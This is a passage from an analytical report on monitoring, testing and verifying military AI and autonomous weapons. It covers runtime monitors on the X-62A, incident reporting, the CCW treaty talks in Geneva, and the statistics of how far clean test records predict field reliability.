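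The American military has some experience of learning from fielded models. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) describes Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone video. Users accepted a model after comparing its performance in operational conditions with what they had achieved without AI, and their comments then guided updates. The comparison with existing practice is sensible, but users' approval is weaker evidence than a score because they may be pleased with a model that repeats their own mistakes.

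### Twenty-two alarms a day

Serious errors may be so rare that even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a recogniser produces 2,000 outputs a day, two of which are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of wrong outputs but also flags 1% of correct ones. On average, about 20 of its 22 daily alarms would be false.

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 a day.
- False alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 = 20.0 a day.
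- Share of alarms that are real: 1.8 / 21.8 = 8%.

The monitor raises about 22 alarms a day, and about 20 of them are false. It also misses one wrong output every five days. Catching every wrong output would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, with fewer than four alarms a day. A buyer should therefore look first at a monitor's false alarm rate.

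Whether 8% is good enough depends on who or what responds to the alarm. Without the monitor, a reviewer would check 1,000 outputs to find one error, but with it the reviewer checks about 12. Checking a day's alarms at five minutes each takes less than two hours. An operator in combat would probably start ignoring the alarms within a week. If each alarm stopped the drone automatically, the force would have 20 needless stops a day and might well disconnect the monitor.

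### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor tracks a system in operation and raises an alarm or overrides the system when it reaches a set limit. The monitor can intervene automatically with few false alarms if the limit is on something instruments measure well, such as altitude or position. Programmers write it as ordinary code, separate from the learned system and short enough for engineers to verify. Nobody has to predict the learned system's commands, because the monitor blocks any that would cross the limit.

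The US Air Force relied on this arrangement when it put AI in control of the X-62A, its modified F-16. The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers left the system unchanged when they installed the AI in 2022.

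Because the monitor stayed fixed, the team could change everything else quickly. They made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The AI flew dogfights against crewed F-16s at distances down to 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots never had to switch it off during them. An inspector who could not keep up with the changes could still have examined the trips once and confirmed before each flight that nobody had altered them.

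Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the same aircraft. It mixes its own commands with the pilot's instead of disconnecting the pilot. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape turn immediately, and finds the smallest margin, h, to any limit along that path. For an altitude floor, the margin is the aircraft's height above the floor. While h is zero or more, the aircraft receives

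command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the monitor starts to take control. With an invented value of 0.01 per foot, the monitor has less than 1% of the control when the predicted margin is 500 feet, half at 70 feet, and all of it at zero.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test scenarios in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet when told to, and never crossed the boundary drawn on the map. But it exceeded its limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity) by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the monitor's model. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. An inspector should therefore want flight tests and a safety margin as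 well as the proof.

The flights did not test the monitor on an AI pilot. A determined human is a demanding substitute, but software may fail in ways that no pilot would think to try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor on a neural network pilot, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues also describe earlier tests of their method on a small quadcopter, which was flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour and stopped before reaching a virtual wall. The quadcopter is closer to the drones that armies use in large numbers.

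The United States is still flight-testing AI-controlled aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in August that the X-62A had made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. According to the Lieber Institute, companies are including runtime monitors in the software they are developing for the air force's planned drone wingmen.

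A drone has no safety pilot to take over, so its designers must choose another safe action. It might return to base, circle, or break off and crash in an empty area. The choice matters most once a weapon has begun its attack, when turning away could send it towards someone else.

### Which limits a programmer can write

A runtime monitor is well suited to enforcing Directive 3000.09's limits on the time and area of an attack, because a clock and a navigation system can measure both. Limits that depend more on what the target is are harder to enforce.

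| Rule | What the monitor would check | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a marked area | Position | False navigation signals |
| Stop after 40 minutes | Clock | A clock that someone has reset |
| Fire only on an operator's command | Signature on the command | A stolen key |
| Attack only vehicles longer than six metres | Measured length | A bus |
| Attack only armoured vehicles | The recogniser's own label | Any error by the recogniser |
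| Do not attack civilians | No measurement answers this | – |

An enemy can transmit false satellite signals that give the drone a wrong position. The monitor can check the satellite position against the estimate from an inertial unit, which tracks the drone's own movements, but that estimate's error grows with time. If it grew by 100 metres a minute, the monitor would have to move the boundary inward by a kilometre after 10 minutes.

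The monitor can enforce the list of permitted target types, but it cannot ensure that the system labels each target correctly. An independent measurement helps with this. One design that the National Academies describe pairs a neural network with rule-based software and uses a third component, an arbiter, to choose between them. If each misses one danger in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Pairing two neural networks does not give the same assurance, because both may misclassify the same unusual image.

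No list of measurements can establish whether a person is a civilian, because that depends on his role, conduct and intentions. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. Similarly, it becomes unlawful to attack a soldier once he is surrendering, even though he is wearing the same clothes. A programmer could train a second model to estimate who is a civilian, but inspectors would then have to examine two learned systems.

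The X-62A team avoided the question in the rules it did write down. A Pentagon account quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, and the last two are largely geometric. A commander can do something similar by confining a weapon to a stretch of sea or desert with no civilians. The monitor can then enforce the boundary, but a person has to judge that the area is free of civilians and notice when it no longer is.

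### Reporting incidents and near misses

A single alert crew may notice a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, which adds to what statistics show about common errors. In Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI recommends that programmes record near misses in a shared repository so that other projects can learn from them. It also recommends watching for unintended uses of a system and having procedures to deactivate it or return it to an earlier version.

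If an operator stops an attack on a bus, a useful report would identify the software version, the conditions, the label and score on the screen, and what made the operator suspicious. Engineers could then search the logs for similar pictures and check whether other units had approved them. The report would also help show whether targeting the bus was an isolated mistake or a sign that the weapon was operating outside its approved conditions. Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the toolkit, requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if its intended environment or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ substantially from what officials approved.

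Crews have reasons not to report incidents, especially if a report could ground their drones or end a career. An auditor can compare their reports with records that crews do not write. If the runtime monitor intervened 30 times in a month and the unit reported two incidents, the auditor should ask about the other 28. But a repository for defence projects does not inform the public or a treaty body.

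### Widening and withdrawing permission

Monitoring has little effect unless the results change what a weapon may do. Commercial developers often release software in stages. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes shadow releases, in which a new model runs alongside the old one without controlling anything, and canary releases, in which a small share of users get the new model first. Results at each stage determine whether the developer extends or reverses the release.

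The X-62A team also moved in stages, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. A plan for a drone's vehicle recogniser might look like this, though the figures are invented.

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to advance | Result that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in shadow, and operators do not see its labels | 90% precision in every kind of terrain | – |
| 2 | Suggests targets in open desert | Three months at 90% precision, with operators rejecting most wrong suggestions | Precision below 85%, or a shift alarm that staff cannot explain within a day |
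| 3 | Suggests targets near roads and villages | – | One confirmed attack on a mislabelled vehicle |

The National Academies expect users to gain confidence in a system for riskier tasks after it performs well in less risky ones. People do come to trust machines this way, but it can mislead them. Labelling a thousand vehicles correctly in the desert is poor evidence that the recogniser will do so near villages, where the vehicles and backgrounds differ. Shadow running addresses this problem because the recogniser can label vehicles near villages for months before anyone acts on its labels.

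Withdrawing an AI system is politically harder than expanding its use. For medical AI, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists narrowing a system's conditions of use and suspending it among the responses to bad results. A commander in the middle of a battle will resist both. The plan should therefore set thresholds for both steps before the weapon is fielded, and name an officer outside the unit who can waive the thresholds in writing. An auditor could then find every time the force kept using a weapon that had failed the force's own standard.

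### When nobody learns what the strike hit

The most serious objection is that scoring requires knowing the facts, which are often hidden in war. An operator sees an explosion but not who was in the truck. The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and investigators reach some places more easily than others. If the recogniser misses a vehicle, nobody may ever know it was there.

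Advocates reply that most outputs do not lead to an attack, so the vehicle survives and a second drone or a passing patrol may identify it later. Units can also drive vehicles of known types through the model's view. These methods can measure how well a system recognises vehicles, which is a large part of what an operator relies on. They do not establish whether the people inside were lawful targets, which still requires investigating the particular strike. A monitor can enforce runtime limits on area and time without knowing what the weapon hit.

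### Jammed links and stolen logs

Commercial monitoring tools usually assume a fast and constant connection. The National Academies warned that most air force operations would lack one, especially in a crisis. But a weapon can carry its own runtime monitor, and staff can download the monitor's log after the weapon lands. The National Academies also proposed putting computing equipment near the front and stationing testers with operational units. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates within hours or days during a war. He has suggested qualifying people in each unit to test AI.

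These replies work for aircraft that return. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, and the drones lost to jamming were probably flying in the hardest conditions, so the surviving logs make the system look better than it is. The drone could send data before it attacks, as in Altmann's scheme. A short message with its software version, position, label and score needs far less bandwidth than video. The force should also tell its auditors how many logs are missing, because a 95% score is much weaker evidence if half the drones never came back.

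Logs are also worth stealing, because they show where a force has flown and what interested it, and an enemy could use a list of the recogniser's mistakes to learn how to fool it. To reduce this risk, a force can encrypt the logs, delete what it no longer needs, and give outside inspectors only hashes and summary figures, much as Gubrud and Altmann propose for engagement records. Domestic auditors with security clearances could open the originals, but a rival state would have to trust figures that the suspected violator had calculated. Continuous monitoring is therefore much stronger as a domestic check than as a way to verify a treaty.

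### When monitoring becomes a formality

A programme can collect every log and still learn nothing if staff close alarms without reading them or raise the threshold until the alarms stop. The Lieber Institute warns that operators may also rely too heavily on a system's recommendations, in which case a low override rate would look like success. Software that assembles compliance reports automatically does not solve these problems. According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), its output is only material for an audit, which still needs independence, authority and a way to make the owner correct faults.

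An auditor can test whether anyone responds to the monitor's alarms. On a training system, the auditor could play recorded pictures of snow to a unit approved to use the recogniser only in desert, and time how long someone takes to restrict its use. The auditor could also check whether alarm thresholds have changed and who approved the changes. The monitor in the earlier example would raise about 650 alarms in a 30-day month, roughly 54 of them real. If the unit had not altered the model, its training or the permitted area in that time, the auditor should ask how it responded to the real alarms.

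## The case that verification will fall short and rules must rest on something else

Most of the methods described so far need the owner's cooperation, which a domestic auditor can often compel but a rival state cannot. The others depend on the chance recovery of wreckage. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply with one. It also recommended research into verifying future agreements, so it evidently thought the obstacle might be temporary.

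Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, were no more optimistic in 2026. They note that AI has nothing like the neutron readings used under the INF Treaty, and they cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters rather than the large plants that nuclear weapons require. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty may be out of date by the time negotiators agree on its text. The point about size is wrong for the largest models, which need enormous data centres, but right for the software that a drone uses to recognise vehicles. Nuclear arms control is also in decline, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

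Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes are one reply to doubts about verification, because they would check for a human command without examining the AI, but owners would have to agree to install them. People who expect verification to fail have to say what rules should rest on instead, and their answers differ widely.

### Banning weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. Its president and the UN Secretary-General repeated this demand in August 2026, according to Kampmark's *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (2026). According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

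The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses draft wording that would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. This could make uncertainty count against the state using the weapon. Under an ordinary ban, an inspector has to prove a breach, so secrecy helps the suspected state. Under the draft wording, a commander needs positive grounds for expecting a certain result, and a state that has no test results for its drone in villages in winter lacks those grounds for using it there. Because the wording concerns effects, nobody has to examine the model's internal workings. A ship's defensive gun that can fire only at fast objects within two kilometres may have quite predictable effects even if nobody can explain how its classifier works.

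But somebody still has to be able to demand the test results. A state can tell its rivals that its drones are predictable, but they can't check this any more easily than they can check anything else about the software. Predictability is also a matter of degree, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the 300 clean runs in the earlier assurance case were enough. The rule is therefore most useful inside a state, where a reviewing lawyer can refuse to approve a weapon.

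A ban on targeting people would be easier to check from wreckage. The ICRC proposes to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example of an excluded target is a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that could attack buses would need to determine who was on board, which no instrument can do. The ICRC's rule avoids this problem because buses are never permitted targets.

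In Zaporizhzhia, examiners found code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack. If such a list included people or buses, it would be strong evidence of a breach of the ICRC's rule, whatever the drone had hit. But encryption could hide the list, and a model may mistake a person for something on it. Armies would also give up a great deal under the rule, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones. The ICRC complained that the draft under discussion in Geneva in July 2026 contained neither restriction.

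### Choosing rules that outsiders can see broken

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past agreements for the American think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. States find a limit desirable when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether states can comply, whether others can verify that they do, and how many countries have to take part. A state's own intelligence services may be enough to verify compliance without inspectors if breaches are visible. For AI, this favours limits on a weapon's physical features or observable behaviour over limits on its software.

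The visibility of breaches also matters because an enemy can retaliate only for those it notices, and CNAS attributes restraint in wartime mainly to fear of reprisals. Some hypothetical examples show how much visibility varies from rule to rule.

| Rule | What an outsider would see if a state broke it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| No armed drones within 20 kilometres of a border | Drones on radar, or wreckage | Autonomous attacks elsewhere |
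| No group of more than ten armed drones | A larger group in flight | A single autonomous drone |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Possibly a target list in wreckage | Drones with encrypted computers |
| A person must approve every attack | Little, unless a drone reacts too fast for a person | Slow autonomous attacks |
| No AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Nothing | Any breach that nobody admits |

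The easiest rules to check have the least to do with human judgement. For example, a limit of ten drones per group would forbid eleven drones that each had an attentive pilot but allow ten that chose their own targets.

States may break a rule even when everyone can see the breach. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Everyone could see the sinkings, but a submarine that surfaced to warn its victim exposed itself to attack, and navies abandoned the rule during the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of limits on submarines to practical difficulties like this. A rule that a person must choose every target could fail in the same way once jamming cuts operators off from their weapons.

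### Building confidence without agreed limits

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Without waiting for a treaty or an inspectorate, a government could publish its procedure for reviewing weapons, invite observers to an exercise, or warn its neighbours before testing a swarm.

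The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent. It required captains to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Neither side inspected the other. The agreement worked partly because the crew of the other ship witnessed each breach.

A rival can observe much less when the subject is software. A state can describe an excellent testing programme and leave out the drones that never went through it. States also fear that openness will expose weaknesses in their forces. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in Geneva in September 2026 that it understood the text under discussion not to require states to share source code or training data.

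Publishing a policy may still be useful domestically. If a ministry has announced that it retests a weapon each time a developer retrains the model, its auditors have a standard to apply, and its employees know when it has not done so.

### Relying on commanders and national law

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey also opposes a binding treaty. There is a serious argument for their position, although it is easy to suspect the motives of states that want to supervise themselves.

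The laws of war bind people and states, whatever software they use. If a drone hits a bus because its model mislabelled the vehicle, a court judging the commander can ask whether testers had approved the drone for use near villages, whether the commander had ignored earlier alarms, and whether the attack could have waited. Courts have long answered such questions from files and witnesses. They do not have to find out why the model made the mistake, and no foreigner has to see the code.

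If a drone kills civilians even though everyone involved acted reasonably, there may be nobody to convict. Commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument that current international proposals fail to close this accountability gap. He cites a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. The evidence that AI identified the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker's own account.

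Self-supervision also depends on a state's willingness to investigate its own forces. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that blamed old data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which still classified the school as a military compound. In November, the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon would also be responsible for investigating a strike by one.

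### Bans without inspectors

Gubrud and Altmann answer the sceptics by pointing out that states have kept several bans that nobody inspects, among them the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Scharre and Lamberth attribute that success partly to how little armies gave up, since the ban is narrow and still allows "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily. Autonomous weapons are far more useful than blinding lasers, which weakens the comparison. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, is a less encouraging precedent because the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

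Researchers at an Uppsala University workshop in April 2026 tried to get beyond single cases. Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- An independent body with rights of access confirms what states report.
- States report on themselves and nobody checks.
- States can raise concerns with one another, without any binding procedure.
- The agreement provides for no oversight at all.

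The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50. States evidently often accept limits without any provision for checking them. The researchers classified how each agreement was designed but did not record how its members behaved, so their data do not show whether states kept to those limits. States can also watch each other without formal oversight. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, and each could count the other's ships from the shore.

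Adding a column for known violations would not solve the problem. Suppose states secretly broke ten of 50 inspected agreements and ten of 50 uninspected ones. If inspectors found nine of the breaches in the first group and outsiders found three in the second, the published record would show violations of 18% of the inspected agreements and only 6% of the rest, so inspection would appear to make compliance worse. States also tend to demand inspectors where they most expect cheating, which would distort the comparison further.

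In *Trust but Quantify*, a second team at the workshop, Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their checks were. The number of checks and the depth of access had the most weight, followed closely by inspections that a state could not delay or refuse and coverage of more stages of a weapon's life. Two American-Russian treaties, START I and New START, scored 59 and 57, the INF Treaty 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons averaged 14 points more than the others, but there were many exceptions, and the team thought politics explained these better than danger did.

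The exact scores deserve little weight, since the Antarctic Treaty received only 17 even though it lets its leading members' observers enter any station at any time. But the broad pattern is plausible. Two rivals with equal reason to fear cheating accepted the most intrusive inspections, while larger groups of states accepted weaker ones. That is discouraging for inspecting autonomous weapons, which dozens of countries can build. Miars and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting duties than on deep access to systems or training data.

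Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They attribute the earlier agreements to a period when rivals felt vulnerable to each other and had enough trust to negotiate. If they are right, better verification tools alone will not lead states to accept independent verification again.

### What the Geneva drafts require

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including the laser ban. None of the protocols provides for an international inspectorate. An expert group of member states met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered part of what an inspector would need.

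| Subject | December 2025 draft | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | States should test and evaluate the weapons, including in realistic simulations | How much testing, and what result is good enough |
| Self-learning | States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Whether it may adjust its own weights |
| Modifications | States should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets | What counts as significant |
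| Incidents | States must have effective internal means of investigating possible violations | Whether anyone outside sees the findings |
| Records | No specific duty to keep them | What a state must store, and for how long |
| Outside verification | No provision | Who, if anyone, checks |

The clause on modifications suits learned systems better than the American triggers for retesting do, because it could require a new legal review of a retrained vehicle recogniser even if the drone's operating modes had not changed. The clause on self-learning covers less than it appears to, because a drone could keep adjusting its weights in flight, and so label vehicles differently, without changing the area, duration or target types of its mission.

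Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft lacked earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the draft required all three, along with explainability, according to the ICRC. Of these requirements, traceability comes closest to a duty to keep records, because nobody can trace a decision without records.

Delegations cut the text again in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph on 3 September that covered manufacturing, as Austria noted. Some states would not accept "shall" in it because that was treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had. He also shortened another paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. A clause on foreign inspectors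 would have been very unlikely to survive these negotiations. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, though Austria later complained about last-minute deletions.

The chair's explanation of the definition may prove the most useful part for inspectors. He recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This avoids the difficulty with Directive 3000.09, which defines semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. He also explained that operators select a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name a class of object and the weapon finds examples of it, the weapon counts as autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore probably count as autonomous under this text, though perhaps not under the directive.

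States could argue indefinitely about which drones meet a definition based on capability, because software alone can add the capability. An inspector would still need evidence about the software.

### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority of the convention's 128 members as supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous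 weapons*), although Jurist describes the 98 states as supporting one or open to negotiating one.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened as the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted.

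The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. In September, Russia had also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. As reported, neither government based its case on the difficulty of verification, so better inspection methods would probably not have changed the result. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

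Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Tefera and colleagues had already recommended the route that produced the ban on cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states began negotiating outside the CCW, which requires consensus, and set a two-year deadline and allowed voting. Tefera and colleagues count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include engagement records and inspections, because no single state could veto them. The cluster munitions treaty does not go that far and relies mainly on its members to report on themselves each year.

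## Do test results predict behaviour in the field?

Most rules on military AI rely on testing. The Geneva draft of December 2025 would also require it, but does not specify how much is enough. An inspector who receives a test report has to judge how much it reveals about the weapon's later behaviour. That depends on how many trials the testers ran and how closely the trials resembled operations. The inspector can calculate what a given number of trials proves, but resemblance is harder to judge and has probably mattered more in the cases with published figures.

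### How much a clean record proves

The 300 clean runs in the earlier assurance case limited the rate of target switching to about 1%. The same calculation works for any number of independent trials, n, and any mistake that has a probability p in each trial. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

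p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. The last column below applies it to a force that makes 2,000 attacks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Wrong attacks this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

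A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%. If the developer then corrects the fault, the count strictly starts again, because the corrected version has not been tested.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed how quickly testing time grows as the permitted failure rate falls. For a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Correcting faults during testing doesn't help enough. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth, but each remaining fault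 was rarer than the last and took longer to find.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American road accidents then killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

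Few people would hold an attack drone to an airliner's standard, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't set a maximum rate of wrong attacks. Until someone sets one, an inspector can't work out how many trials are enough.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testers can reduce the number of trials in several ways, but each adds an assumption that an inspector should examine.

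Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by concentrating on difficult situations. If a drone confuses vehicles only when smoke partly hides them, and smoke is present in 2% of attacks, 300 trials in smoke without a failure show that the overall failure rate is at most 1% of 2%, or 0.02%. Showing the same with randomly chosen trials would take 15,000 trials. But the 300 trials are not enough if the drone also fails in some other situation that nobody suspected.

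Testers can also give partial weight to trials of earlier versions. Suppose version 6 had 3,000 clean trials, and testers count each as a tenth of a trial of version 7. With 300 clean trials of version 7, they have the equivalent of 600, which lowers the limit to 0.5%. But the one-tenth weight is a judgement, and if the update introduced a new fault, the old trials are worth nothing.

Simulation allows many trials to be run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system making one decision a month could be tested to even the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. A drone that decides once per flight whether to attack is closer to that case than an autopilot is, since an autopilot makes ten or more decisions a second. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 simulated attacks would take 50 minutes, although a realistic simulation would be much slower.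 The National Academies also recommend simulation for situations that are too rare or difficult to film.

However, simulated trials measure failures in the simulator. The real failure rate could be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of attacks in which the simulator and reality disagree. To measure that disagreement, testers have to fly real attacks and simulate each one. If 300 such pairs all agree, the rule of three shows only that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Even a million simulated attacks would then leave the upper limit on the real failure rate at about 1%. Simulation is more useful for finding faults and choosing which real flights to pay for than for proving that faults are rare.

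Developers do base their simulations on data from real flights. According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, the German company Helsing destroyed about 30 drones a week for roughly two years and used data from the flights in its simulator. That is about 3,000 flights, but Helsing was developing the drone throughout, so no single version was flown 3,000 times.

### When the trials differ from operations

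The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and have the same mix of situations as operations. Range testing often breaks both assumptions. Suppose testers fly 30 runs on each of ten days, and runs on the same day tend to give similar results because the light, weather and target vehicles are the same. A standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per day and r is the correlation between results from the same day. If r is 0.2, the 300 runs provide only as much information as about 44 independent runs, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%.

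A difference in the mix of situations can do more damage. Suppose a vehicle recogniser is 95% accurate in the conditions that testers tried and 60% accurate in conditions they did not. In the field, 70% of its pictures come from tested conditions and 30% from untested ones. Its accuracy there will be

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%

The error rate has roughly tripled, from 5% to 15.5%, even though the test report was correct. If winter reverses the mix, the error rate rises to 29.5%.

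An inspector would not normally know the 60% figure. From the test report and the 70/30 mix alone, the inspector could conclude only that field accuracy was between 66.5% and 96.5%. Another 10,000 trials in the tested conditions would barely narrow that range. Fifty trials in the untested conditions would establish accuracy there to within about 14 percentage points, and overall field accuracy to within about four. The most useful part of a test report may therefore be its list of conditions, which an inspector can compare with those in which the force operates.

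The US Air Force found a much larger drop in an experimental program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior air force intelligence official, described the trial in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At first the program's data came from a sensor with a slanting view, and the target was one surface-to-surface missile. The developers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With this second sensor, the program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence level was 90%.

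The 90% was the program's confidence score, not an earlier test result. Air Force Times reports the 25% as the result in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. The trial supports advocates of testing in one respect, because it exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the program. But it also shows that a confidence score may be of little use in unfamiliar conditions, since an operator who saw 90% on the screen would have had no warning of the failure.

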